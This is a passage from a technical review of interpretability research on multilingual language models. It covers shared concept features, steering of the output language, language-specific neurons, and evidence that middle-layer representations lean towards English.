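In the French prompt, a small set of attention heads linked "small" to "large". Features for "opposite" at the collecting position contributed to these heads' attention scores, as did features for adjectives at the position of "petit". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features inside these heads, *grand* became much less likely and the model began to predict words such as *peu* and *faible*, and *petit* itself. Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect. The instruction to give an opposite therefore works at least partly by directing attention, which the first graphs could not show. Kamath and colleagues report this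 analysis only for French, so it is not yet known whether the same heads make this link in English and Chinese.

### Changing the operation, the operand and the language

If the three parts are separate, we should be able to change one without changing the others. Lindsey and colleagues tried this for each part in all three prompts. The strengths below are multiples of a feature's normal activity, and a negative value pushes the feature below zero.

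| Part changed | Features suppressed | Features added | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | antonym, −5× | synonym, +6× | *little* | *minuscule* | word for "tiny" |
| Operand | "small", −0.5× | "hot", +1.5× | *cold* | *froid* | word for "cold" |
| Language | current language, −5× | new language, +6× | 大 | *big* | *grand* |

The synonym features came from an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small", and the "hot" features came from an English prompt asking for the opposite of "hot". Both sets worked in French and Chinese prompts, and the model answered in the language of the prompt. If the model had a separate antonym procedure for each language, the English features would not have worked in the other two. The averaged-concept test in Llama 2 supported shared representations across languages for nouns, and this result extends that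 conclusion to an operation on a concept.

Synonym features are also more than antonym features with the sign reversed. The directions that activate the two kinds of feature overlap somewhat, with positive inner products in every case, and the directions they write in are at most slightly opposed.

The operation swap required about four times normal activity in all three languages, as one would expect if they share a single mechanism. At that strength, though, the swap cannot show that these features alone normally control the operation. The prompt still contains the word for "opposite", and features outside the chosen group may continue to transmit it. The operand swap is more convincing because it needed only one and a half times normal activity.

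Lindsey and colleagues also measured what happened to the rest of the circuit. In the operation swap, the features for saying "large" fell to 20% of their normal activity or less, while those for "small", "opposite" and the quotation mark stayed at 100%. These results agree with the graph, but some of that agreement follows from the procedure. Up to a chosen layer, the researchers hold the altered features at their new values and block indirect effects, so any effect they measure before that layer must agree with the graph's direct links. They regard the model's output as the most important check, and the procedure doesn't force the model to write *minuscule*.

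Lindsey and colleagues swapped the language in the first few layers at the last position, before the answer was available there. This is compatible with the patching results, in which the output language was in place before the answer. The features for saying "large" in the old language fell to between 18% and 39% of their normal level. The shared features stayed at or slightly above normal in two of the three swaps. In the third, two groups that were supposed to be independent of language fell to 65% and 76%, though the model still produced the correct word. Because the swap used six times normal strength, it is hard to tell whether these drops reflect a real link between language and meaning or just the force of the intervention.

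### How much of the circuit is shared

The groups that the researchers labelled as multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 are active in all three prompts, but only 10 appear in all three finished graphs, because a feature can be active without having much influence on the answer. The full graph for even a short prompt is too large to read, so a pruning step keeps only the most influential parts. According to Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. Of the 17 features missing from at least one graph, 7 were inactive in at least one prompt, and the other 10 were active in all three but had too little influence in at least one to survive pruning.

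Neither count is an estimate of how much of the model's whole computation is shared. The researchers put features into these groups because they responded to many languages, so a high count is partly a result of how they chose the features. And 20 out of 27 may be close to the best case, because the prompt is about "small", one of the most common adjectives in any language.

Three more sets of prompts, which asked for the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold in English, French and Chinese, gave similar results. In each case, a few features active in all three languages, such as "eggplant", "colour" and "say purple", lay on 10–58% of the paths through the graph but made up only 0.8–2.6% of its nodes. These prompts are weaker tests of the separation between meaning and language. The symbol for gold, for instance, is *Au* in all three languages, so the model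 doesn't have to select a language.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, later produced an attribution graph of the same French prompt for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They caution that such a graph is an "execution trace", a record of one run. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. Likewise, the three graphs show how Haiku got from "small" to "large", but it could handle a rarer adjective, a longer sentence or a fourth language differently.

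### Overlap in translated paragraphs

To find out whether the sharing is general, Lindsey and colleagues needed a measure that did not depend on reading graphs. They took paragraphs on a range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. For the sets of features $A$ and $B$ active in two versions, they computed the intersection over union at each layer:

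$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The measure is fairly strict. If two versions each activate 1,000 features and have 400 in common, the union contains 1,600 and the score is 25%, even though 40% of each version's features are shared.

Some features are active in almost any text, so a score above zero means little by itself. The baseline was therefore the score for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Overlap between translations above this baseline must come from the content or from something else the translations share, such as layout or numerals.

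Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while features in the middle layers were shared more across languages. We would expect this pattern from the traced prompts, where French features process the input words in the early layers and produce the output words in the late layers.

The researchers ran the same test on a smaller model with 18 layers. Haiku's lead in shared features was largest for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. English and French shared more features in both models, and the gap between the models was smaller. Languages with a common alphabet also share many tokens, so they may be easier for a weak model to link. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, puts the overall difference at more than twofold and says that shared circuitry increases with model scale. Two models are weak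 evidence of a trend. Each also had its own transcoder, and how finely a transcoder divides concepts affects the measured overlap, even for the same model.

That last problem probably makes the measured overlap too low. Transcoders often split a concept into several narrow features, and two of these could have the same function in different languages without being counted as shared. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the generalisation they find as a lower bound.

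Anthropic also suggests in its summary that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another. The overlap test does not measure this, and other models recall facts unevenly across languages, which is a reason to doubt it.

Anthropic's September 2025 *Circuits Updates* reported that the overlap was higher for longer texts. This could be an artifact of the measurement. A feature counts as active if it responds anywhere in the text, however weakly, so a longer text gives features more chances to activate by accident. Features that track position in the text could also inflate the score, since they would be active whatever the text was about. The more interesting explanation is that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads, and that this representation is shared between languages.

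To separate the two, the researchers compared only the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, and then only the last sentences. Last sentences are no longer than first ones on average, so accidental activity should affect both about equally, but the last sentences usually overlapped more. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first ones. Features for position in the text would have raised the overlap of last sentences in both comparisons, so this difference is good evidence against that explanation.

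It is less clear what the additional shared features represent. By the last sentence the model has read the whole paragraph, so much of the increase might come from features for the paragraph's general topic, without any closer match in the meaning of the sentence itself. Anthropic asks readers to treat the update like remarks at a lab meeting, and the sentence test covers only English and French. Still, the length effect is a reason for care with comparisons, since two studies of the same model could report different amounts of sharing because one used longer texts.

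### English as the default output

In Haiku, the shared features that favour saying "large" often have stronger direct links to the English words *large* and *big* than to their French or Chinese counterparts. When it produces *grand*, the model relies more on the intermediate features for saying "large" in French.

English quotation marks also work differently from French ones. The features for an English quotation mark have a weak and mixed direct effect on the features for saying "large" in English. They act mainly through double inhibition, suppressing features that would themselves suppress the English word. One of these quotation-mark features has its strongest negative link to a feature that raises the score of "large" in Romance languages such as French and lowers it in other languages, most of all in English.

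The toy case from the first section can illustrate this. The state there carried "large" with strength 3, and slightly unequal weights gave *big* a score of 3.6 and *grand* a score of 3. Now add a Romance feature, with activity $r$, that raises *grand* and lowers *big*:

$$z_{\text{grand}} = 3 + r, \qquad z_{\text{big}} = 3.6 - r$$

In a French prompt, $r$ is 1, and *grand* scores 4 while *big* scores 2.6. Suppose another prompt gives no clear sign of its language, and $r$ has a stray activity of 0.2. *Big* then scores 3.4 and *grand* 3.2, which gives *big* 55% of the probability. An English quotation mark reduces $r$ to zero, and *big* rises to 65% without any feature promoting it. English is the default in the sense that the model favors it when no features for other languages are active, and English cues mostly work by suppressing those features.

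Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual and that English is its default output. This supports at most the milder form of the English hypothesis, because the bias toward English they describe is in the links from shared features to words.

The evidence for the default is also weaker than the evidence for shared meaning. It comes from the graphs for one concept, and none of the three interventions isolates the double inhibition. Turning English features on and French ones off made the model write *big*, but an ordinary direct link would have produced the same result. Inhibition is hard to detect with this method because a suppressed feature is inactive and so does not appear in the graph. Researchers usually have to compare two well-chosen prompts to notice it.

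A more direct test would be to remove a language's features and put nothing in their place. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, tried a version of this in Gemma-2-2B with a Spanish prompt about the sport Michael Jordan plays. The model normally continued with *baloncesto*, but after the intervention it continued in English about the Boston Celtics. However, they set the features to −2 times their normal value, and the group included features for non-English text in general. Pushing those below zero may actively favour English, so setting them to zero would have been a fairer test of whether the model defaults to English. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on a more even mix of languages would have a default language.

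## How the output language is selected

Lindsey and colleagues made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer a French prompt in English by swapping a few groups of features in the early layers. Because the prompt and the expected answer were both in French, the experiment could not separate several tasks a model has to do. Suppose someone writes in English: "I'm eating out in Lyon tonight. Write a note in French telling the waiter about my nut allergy." The model has to recognise that the message is in English, infer that the note should be in French, keep writing in French until the note ends, and pick the French form of each word. Many experiments on "language control" test two or three of these tasks at once.

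### Which experiments test which job

Recognising the input language is the easiest task to detect in a model. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) reduced each final-layer state of two small models to one number, its position along the direction in which the states varied most. A simple classifier identified the language from that number alone with 96–100% accuracy. But in ordinary text, the language a model has just read is also the language it should write next, so the number could represent either the input language or the output language.

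In translation prompts, the input and output languages differ. In the patching experiments of Dumas and colleagues, the state at the last position encoded the target language, not just the language of the input word. *Translation Heads* (2026) finds that some attention heads mainly drive the choice of target language, others mainly preserve the meaning, and few do both. Steering a small subset of heads also greatly improved translation from prompts that mentioned neither the task nor the languages, so the added vectors could supply the task and language information that the model would normally have to infer.

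A model can only fail to stay in the intended language over a longer text. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion* (2025) examines "confusion points", the positions where a model abruptly switches to an unintended language. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* identifies small groups of neurons that track the intended language, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that a Chinese feature becomes more active in the tokens before a model slips into Chinese. Steering experiments provide less evidence about how models stay in a language, because they tend to generate only a few dozen tokens.

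Most of the evidence on word forms comes from the last layers, where Haiku has features for saying "large" in French, and from experiments that retrain only those layers.

### Finding language features and neurons

To find language features, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same sentences in ten languages through two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Because the content is the same in every language, features that respond differently should mostly reflect the language itself. The researchers scored every feature $s$ for every language $L$ with a monolinguality metric:

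$$\mu_s^L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_L|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_L} f_s(x), \qquad \gamma_s^L = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L} \mu_s^I, \qquad \nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

$\mathcal{D}_L$ is the set of residual-stream states from text in $L$, $f_s(x)$ is the feature's activity on state $x$, and $K$ is the number of languages. The score $\nu_s^L$ is the feature's average activity in one language minus its average in the others. If the only languages are French, Spanish and Japanese, a feature with average activities of 9, 3 and 0 scores 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 for French. A feature for commas that is equally active in all three scores zero. For most languages, one feature scored far above the rest.

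The metric doesn't always separate features specific to one language from features shared by related languages. A feature with an average activity of 9 in French and Spanish and zero in the other eight languages would score 9 − 9/9 = 8 for both French and Spanish, because the related language raises the average over the other nine languages to only 1. Deng and colleagues found overlaps of this sort. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

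A feature could score well just by detecting French words. To test whether features also respond to context, the researchers had GPT-4o write short sentences that ended in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. When the sentence began in Spanish, the Spanish feature was more active on French and Korean nouns than when those nouns stood alone, and the features for the nouns' own languages were less active. Both effects were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French than for Korean. So the Spanish feature also responds to the language of the surrounding text, which a model must track to quote a foreign word and then continue in Spanish.

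Other researchers look for language-specific neurons in the model itself, which avoids training an autoencoder. The usual method is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) describes step by step. Let $p_z$ be the probability that a neuron is active on text in language $z$, where "active" means that its value is above zero, as *Neural FOXP2* (2026) specifies. Dividing by the sum over languages gives shares $q_z$, whose entropy is

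$$H = -\sum_z q_z \log q_z, \qquad q_z = \frac{p_z}{\sum_{z'} p_{z'}}$$

A neuron that is active on 40% of French tokens, 5% of Spanish tokens and 5% of Japanese tokens has shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and an entropy of about 0.64. A neuron that is equally active on all three languages has the maximum entropy, about 1.10. Researchers keep the neurons with the lowest entropy. They also require a minimum $p_z$, because a neuron that is active on 0.4%, 0.05% and 0.05% of tokens has the same shares but is rarely active.

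*Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to four models and 21 languages. The language-specific neurons it found clustered in the deeper layers. Related languages shared some of them, and languages with non-Latin scripts had more specialised ones. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) finds that English has the fewest such neurons in every model tested, while Quechua, Swahili and Tamil have very many in some models. English may have so few because it dominates training, so the neurons that English text uses are general ones that other languages use too. LAPE would exclude those by design. The low count also fits the account of Haiku in which English is the default, since a default language needs fewer features to promote it.

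### From reading the language to changing it

Since a model may not use a language signal that a classifier can read, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, tested single features by changing them in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 1,000 English sentences with translations into each of Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French, and looked for the features whose average activity differed most between English and the other language. Then they gave the model an English text to continue and raised one feature at one layer:

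$$h' = h + \Delta_j\, d_j$$

Here $h$ is the residual-stream state, $d_j$ is the feature's direction, and $\Delta_j$ is the feature's average activity in the target language minus its average in English. In the best cases the model continued in the target language 90% of the time, as judged by an automatic language identifier. Middle-to-late layers worked best.

This result is more convincing than the swap in Haiku because the edit is smaller. Adding $\Delta_j$ raises the feature only to about its level in real text of the target language, whereas the Haiku swap used six times normal activity. The researchers also report that the meaning survived, based on a model that scores sentence similarity across languages, but their examples preserve the meaning less closely than that suggests. When asked to continue "Artificial intelligence is important because", Gemma normally wrote about solving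 problems. When steered towards Spanish, it wrote that artificial intelligence is the intelligence human beings have and no other animal can have.

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) directly compared how well language can be decoded with how well it can be controlled in Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each layer and language pair, the study used 20,000 pairs of translated sentences to find the direction that best separated the two languages. It then added a multiple of that direction to the model's states during generation. As a baseline, it added random directions of the same length.

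In Qwen, steering towards Chinese at layer 18 with five times the normal difference between English and Chinese made 99.4% of the characters in replies to English prompts Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of equal size. For Chinese prompts, steering towards English left 0.1% Chinese characters, compared with 86.6% for a random push. So the language can be read from this direction, and steering along it has a large effect on the output that random pushes of the same size did not reproduce. In Llama, the control was less clean because random pushes in the late layers also caused some drift in language.

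The layers where steering worked differed by model and by language pair:

| Direction of the switch | Qwen 3.5-2B (24 layers) | Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 17–23, with strong resistance at 12 | 4–6 and 11–16 |
| English to Spanish | 5–7 and 17–21 | 4–10 and 14–16 |

In Qwen, switching back to English was easier. Chinese-to-English steering worked without difficulty at layer 12, and Spanish-to-English steering worked best at layers 12–17. Srivastav suggests that Qwen moves from language-agnostic meaning to the grammar of a particular language at layer 12, so steering there disrupts both. This is a guess, and Llama has no such layer. Steering at the final layer of each model switches the language very readily, but the output tends to become repetitive. In Qwen, however, steering there with half the normal difference produced 98.1% Chinese characters and little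 repetition.

These ranges show where an added signal can still change the output language, but not where the model normally selects it. A signal added at layer 5 may work only because layers 6 to 20 carry it forward. Removing the signal is a better test of where selection happens. Srivastav set Qwen's coordinate on the Chinese–English axis to its average over the two languages. In the early and middle layers, this edit left replies to Chinese prompts at 89% Chinese characters. At layer 24, it cut that share to 17.6%, and the model mostly wrote English. In Llama's last layer, the same edit cut the share from 93.4% to 26%. Either the coordinate isn't needed in the earlier layers or later layers can restore what the edit removed.

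The edit is also a fairer test of an English default than the edit on the Michael Jordan prompt in Gemma, which pushed non-English features well below zero. This edit leaves the state halfway between the two languages, and both models still favour English.

Srivastav concludes that steering changes only the linguistic form, partly because Llama refused a harmful request in Spanish before steering and in English afterward. But in one of the study's examples, the content changed too. Given a Chinese news item about Bob Dylan, Qwen replied in Chinese that Dylan had won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. Steered to English at layer 18, it replied that he had never won the prize. Perhaps the model retrieves facts differently once the language has changed, as one would expect from work on factual recall. Either way, fluent text in the new language does not show that the content stayed the same.

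### How concentrated the control is

A single feature can switch the output language in up to 90% of cases. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that do the same in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found many linked to particular languages, but none that controlled the output language by itself. Their test used a version of the antonym task from Haiku, with prompts asking for the opposites of six words in nine languages, 54 prompts in all. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to each answer, then measured how well that contribution separated prompts in one language from the rest. Hundreds of neurons strongly separated a language, compared with tens for a concept or for the scale the concept belongs to, such as temperature. The language neurons appeared at all depths, with a large peak in the final layers.

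A single neuron can sometimes change a model's answer. In the same model, changing the activity of one neuron for naming state capitals was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of the test questions. Language control seems to be more spread out than that.

The count of language neurons is probably too high. All six prompts in a language share a template, so a neuron that responds to the French word for "opposite" would perfectly separate French from the other languages even if it had no effect on the output language.

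The neuron result and the single-feature result are compatible, because a feature is a direction in the residual stream and many neurons can write to it. In the toy case from the first section, *grand* leads *big* by $2F - 0.2L$, where $F$ is the strength of "French" and $L$ the strength of "large". If $L$ is 3 and 100 neurons each contribute 0.01 to $F$, then $F$ is 1 and the lead is 1.4. Turning off one neuron lowers the lead to 1.38, and the model writes *big* only once more than 70 are off. But a researcher who edits the direction itself can set $F$ to zero in a single step, which also makes the model write *big*.

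Even the direction is probably not the only one. Deng and colleagues removed language features from the residual stream by projection,

$$x' = x - \hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{\top} x$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length one. They measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Removing the top two features of a language hurt that language far more than the others. For French, removing both features at once did more damage in some layers than the two separate removals added together. That is the pattern we'd expect if the two features back each other up. The damage to Spanish and Japanese was roughly the sum of the separate effects. One limitation is that poorer prediction of French text could mean that the model expects English words or that its French has become worse, and only the former concerns selection.

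Srivastav's results also suggest redundancy, since removing one axis did not fully suppress the language, especially for Spanish. *Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) used cross-layer transcoders in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B to compare three ways of choosing the features that control language: by how strongly they respond, by how often they respond, and by descriptions of them that a language model wrote. All three could change the output language, and frequency worked best overall. This suggests that no single short list of features is indispensable, although the lists may overlap. The study also removed features to test for redundancy and interprets the outcome as evidence of "representation divergence", but that term does not specify how many features must be removed before control fails.

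Gurgurov and colleagues turned off language neurons in growing numbers. With the neurons for English or French off, the models switched to another language with plenty of training data, such as Russian or Arabic, rather than producing gibberish. *Language Arithmetics* calls this a fallback, and the order of the fallback languages varied somewhat between models. Several languages therefore seem to be available at once with different strengths, so when the strongest is weakened, the model uses the next strongest. English often persisted even with its own neurons off, which *Language Arithmetics* attributes to a robust preference for English. Another possible explanation is that LAPE, which finds few English neurons, may have missed most of what supports English.

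Turning off the neurons of the input language and turning on those of another changed the output language, even when the two languages were very different. This worked less well for languages with little training data, and it can only produce a language that the model has learned to write.

### Right answer, wrong language

If selecting a language is separate from working out what to say, models should sometimes get one right and the other wrong. Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *CoCo-CoLa*, measured how often this happens. The name stands for "correct concept, correct language". They used general-knowledge questions that exist in parallel versions in several languages, and kept the ones whose correct answer looks different in English and in the language of the question. (A name like "Paris" would count as right in both.) For questions in language $L$, the CoCo-CoLa ratio is

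$$\text{CoCo-CoLa}(L) = \frac{|C_{L \to L}|}{|C_{L \to L}| + |C_{L \to en}|}$$

where $C_{L \to L}$ is the set of correct answers in $L$ and $C_{L \to en}$ the set of correct answers in English. A ratio of 20% means that four out of five correct answers came in English.

The researchers trained four models on the task, three Llama models and Gemma-3-4B, either in English only or in the language of the later test. The results for Gemma are typical:

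| Training on the task | French questions: correct in either language | of these, in French | Hindi questions: correct in either language | of these, in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18.7% | 50.8% | 12.6% | 40.9% |
| English only | 65.2% | 19.2% | 47.8% | 9.4% |
| language of the test | 63.2% | 90.1% | 49.7% | 97.2% |

After English training, the model answered French questions about as well as it did after French training. Counting only answers in French would give about 12.5% correct and suggest that the skill had hardly transferred. Across all models and languages, 9–20% of correct answers were in the language of the question after English training, compared with 77–97% after training in that language. Total accuracy was not always so similar, and for Portuguese questions in Llama-3.1-8B it was 60.8% after English training and 42.9% after Portuguese training.

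The experiment largely produces the error it measures, because a model trained only on English answers may learn to answer in English as part of the task. This hardly matters for whether the choice of language can be separated from the content of the answer, since the same few rounds of training improved the answers and damaged the choice of language. But a model could also answer in the wrong language because it stores English and French facts separately and uses the English ones when it fails to retrieve the French ones. CoCo-CoLa doesn't rule that out, so evidence for shared concepts has to come from experiments like those of Dumas and colleagues.

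Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, distinguish two failure modes. In a "language consistency bottleneck" the answer is right but in the wrong language. In a "multilingual transfer bottleneck" it is in the right language, but the model fails at a task that it can do in English. They tested Qwen-3-32B and BLOOM-7.1B on multiple-choice questions (the MMLU benchmark), school mathematics (MGSM) and questions about a passage (XQuAD). The prompts came in four versions:

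- everything in the target language
- English instructions with a question in the target language
- a wrong English answer added as a distraction
- the correct answer offered in both languages

When the whole prompt was in the target language, Qwen answered MMLU questions in that language 45.2% of the time and got 51.8% right. With English instructions, it answered in the target language only 8.4% of the time, but its accuracy rose to 60.5%. On XQuAD, BLOOM answered in the target language 98.3% of the time but scored only 4.2 out of 100.

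An English instruction followed by a Hindi question leaves some doubt about which language the user wants, so Qwen may sometimes have replied in English because it inferred that the user wanted English, not because it couldn't write Hindi. Tamo and colleagues attribute BLOOM's low scores to limited ability, so BLOOM is a poor example of a model that can do the task only in English. But it does show that a model can keep to a language while barely understanding the question. Qwen's accuracy also rose as it moved into English, which suggests that the two abilities are separable but not independent.

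### Retraining only the upper layers

Both studies then tested whether training only the last layers would correct the output language. Rahmati and colleagues took models trained on English questions and trained them further on another language with most of the network frozen. In the smallest Llama, they compared training the last six of 16 layers with training the first five, which have a similar number of parameters, and the first ten. Training the last layers gave the highest CoCo-CoLa ratio and the highest accuracy, close to that of a model trained entirely in the new language. The larger models showed the same pattern, with smaller differences in accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma.

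Training on a mixed set of just 200 examples per language also raised the average ratio, to between 78% and 87% depending on the model. However, the share of questions answered correctly in either language was 4 to 12 percentage points lower on average than after English training alone. Either the last layers affect more than the choice of language, or 200 examples are too few to adjust that choice without disturbing something else.

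Tamo and colleagues retrained even less: the last layer of BLOOM and the last two of Qwen. That is about 5% of Qwen's parameters and 7% of BLOOM's. They trained on 2,000 examples from business subjects and kept another 500 for validation, with English instructions and with reasoning and answers in the language of the question. They tested the models on other subjects and compared the results with training all layers and with training a random selection of layers. For Qwen, with English instructions:

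| Layers trained | MMLU: right language | MMLU: correct | MGSM: right language | MGSM: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8.4% | 60.5% | 6.8% | 57.0% |
| all | 99.9% | 78.8% | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| last two | 99.6% | 74.4% | 98.6% | 84.6% |
| random | 98.3% | 1.7% | 53.8% | 0.0% |

Training only the last two layers corrected the output language as well as training every layer did, with slightly lower accuracy. But training randomly chosen layers also produced the right language 98.3% of the time on MMLU, so the last layers are not the only place where training can enforce a language. The last layers differ in that training them preserved the model's ability to do the task, while training the random layers destroyed it. This loss is odd because training every layer, including the randomly chosen ones, improved performance on the task. The training settings may be part of the reason.

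The researchers also compared states in different languages after training and found the middle layers as similar as before. This was almost certain, because those layers were frozen and must produce the same states for the same prompt. The researchers take the similarity as evidence that the repair left shared meaning untouched, but the fact that accuracy held up is better evidence.

Patching shows that the residual stream carries information about which language the user wants well before the last two layers, so the retraining results don't mean that the model works out the language there. A simpler explanation is that training made these layers respond more strongly to a language signal that was already present. In the toy case, this would mean a larger weight on "French" in the row for *grand*, with $F$ unchanged. The last two layers can also read the prompt through their own attention,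 so they may infer some of this information themselves.

Training the model to reply in the right language did little to help with questions it couldn't already answer. When the XQuAD prompts contained a wrong English answer, training Qwen's last two layers raised the share of replies in the right language from 42.0% to 97.6%, but the task score rose only from 15.8 to 18.1.

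## Evidence that internal representations lean towards English

Models tend to fall back on English when researchers weaken the signal for another language. One explanation is that they work in English all along and translate at the end. But "working in English" can mean three different things:

- On the translation reading, the model settles on an English word, and later layers work out the French or Chinese word from it.
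- On the concept reading, the model goes straight from a shared concept to the French or Chinese word, but English has shaped the concept, which lies closer to English words than to others.
- On the output reading, the shared concept has no lean. English has an advantage only in the steps that turn concepts into words, as it seems to in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers have not settled on one of these. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) still presents the translation and concept readings as competing accounts. They predict different things:

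| Test | Translation reading | Concept reading | Output reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens on the middle layers | English words of every kind | English words, mainly for words with a meaning of their own | English words |
| Double meanings of English words turning up in French | often | sometimes | no more than those of other languages |
| Steering with vectors taken from English text | works best | works best or nearly so | works no better than other languages |
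| Removing the signal for the wanted language | English output | English output | English output |

The most common evidence, English words in the lens, fits all three readings. The toy case from the first section shows why the concept and output readings are hard to tell apart. There the state for "large" was (3, 0), and the lean towards English came entirely from the vocabulary: the lens gave *big* 65% because its row had a weight of 1.2 on "large", against 1 for *grand*. If both words have a weight of 1 and the state itself leans towards English, at (3, −0.3), *big* scores 3.3 and *grand* 2.7, and *big* again gets 65%. How near a state is to a word depends on both, so the lens can't show which one is responsible for the lean.

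### The English middle layers of Llama 2

Wendler and colleagues ran the founding study on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. With 89.7% English in their training text, these models are a natural place to look for a lean. The researchers needed prompts with one obvious next word that belongs to only one language. (A token such as "an" is common in English, French and German.) They used three tasks, shown here with the Chinese word for "flower":

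| Task | How the prompt ends | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Français: "fleur" - 中文: " | 花 |
| Repetition | 中文: "花" - 中文: " | 花 |
| Cloze (fill in the blank) | a Chinese sentence about a "___" that people give as a gift and find in gardens | 花 |

The translation and repetition prompts begin with four solved examples and the cloze prompts with two. The researchers chose Chinese words that are a single token in Llama 2's vocabulary and have a single-token English translation. This gave 139 Chinese words for repetition and cloze, and 353 prompts for translation from German, French and Russian into Chinese. They also tested 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, leaving out any that began with the same token as their English translations. At every layer, they used the lens to read the probabilities of 花 and *flower* at the last position.

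In the translation and cloze tasks, neither word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Then *flower* rose sharply. 花 grew slowly, overtook it late and shot up in the last five layers. The pattern was the same at all three model sizes, and for translation into Chinese in the 70B model it falls into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens reading | Leading language |
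|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

Entropy measures how uncertain the lens's reading is. Fourteen bits corresponds to an even choice among about 16,000 tokens, half of Llama 2's vocabulary, so the lens reveals almost nothing in the early layers. One to two bits corresponds to an even choice among two to four tokens, so by layer 41 the lens gives a fairly definite answer, which is usually a translation of the correct word into another language.

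Wendler and colleagues also drew a map that places each state close to the words that the lens makes likely. English and Chinese words formed separate clusters, and the states passed through the English cluster on their way to the Chinese one. They take this to mean that a middle state favours English words in general, as well as the correct one. The concept of a flower alone should not have that effect, so the states may also contain a general bias towards English.

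These were very simple tasks, but Wu and colleagues found the same lean towards English in ordinary text. They gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages. Between layers 17 and 31, the lens assigned a higher probability to the English translation of the next Chinese token than to the Chinese token itself. Similarly, for an unfinished sum such as "8=5+", the English word "three" was about as probable as the numeral 3 until around layer 25.

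Wu and colleagues then used English sentences to change how the models completed sums. They took the difference between states from English sentences that called for two neighbouring numbers, and added it to the state at the plus sign of a sum such as "4=1+3". The models often wrote 2 instead of 3 and then added 1 to correct the sum, with a success rate above 90% at the best intervention strength. So states from English text and arithmetic share directions that the models use. The experiment would be stronger evidence about English in particular if it had also tested Chinese number words, which might work just as well.

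### How much of a middle state is about words

If the 70B model really turns *fleur* into *flower* before it finds 花, one might expect its middle states to resemble the vocabulary vector for *flower*. Wendler and colleagues measured this with what they call token energy:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\lVert \hat{U}h \rVert^2 \,/\, \lVert h \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\lVert \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top} \rVert_F^2}$$

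Here $h$ is the state, $v$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $\hat{U}$ is the unembedding matrix with every row scaled to length one. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the state and the rows, which measures how closely the state lines up with the vocabulary as a whole. The denominator is the average squared cosine between pairs of rows. The subscript $F$ means squaring every entry of the matrix and adding up the results. A state has an energy of 100% if it lines up with the vocabulary as closely as a typical token does.

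A low token energy means that most of the state has no effect on the lens's word scores. For example, suppose the toy state has a third number that no word's row uses. The state (3, 0, 0) has a token energy of about 104%, and the state (3, 0, 15) has a token energy of about 20%, but *big* and *grand* each have exactly the same score in both states.

In the 70B model, token energy stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as the decoded words switched from English to Chinese. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers work in a "concept space" only partly aligned with words, which leaves the remaining directions free to hold context and the target language. On this concept reading, English words come up because the concepts lie closer to them than to Chinese words. English is then a semantic pivot rather than a lexical one, and the last layers turn the concept into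 a Chinese word without first going through *flower*.

The measurement is weaker evidence for that choice than it seems. In the last layers, where the model has selected a Chinese word, token energy is still only 30%, so 20% in layers 41–70 doesn't rule out a definite English word there. The model might also store an English word in a form other than its output vector, such as one closer to its input embedding. Low token energy is evidence against a state that encodes only *flower*, but a model translating from English would have to store the target language as well.

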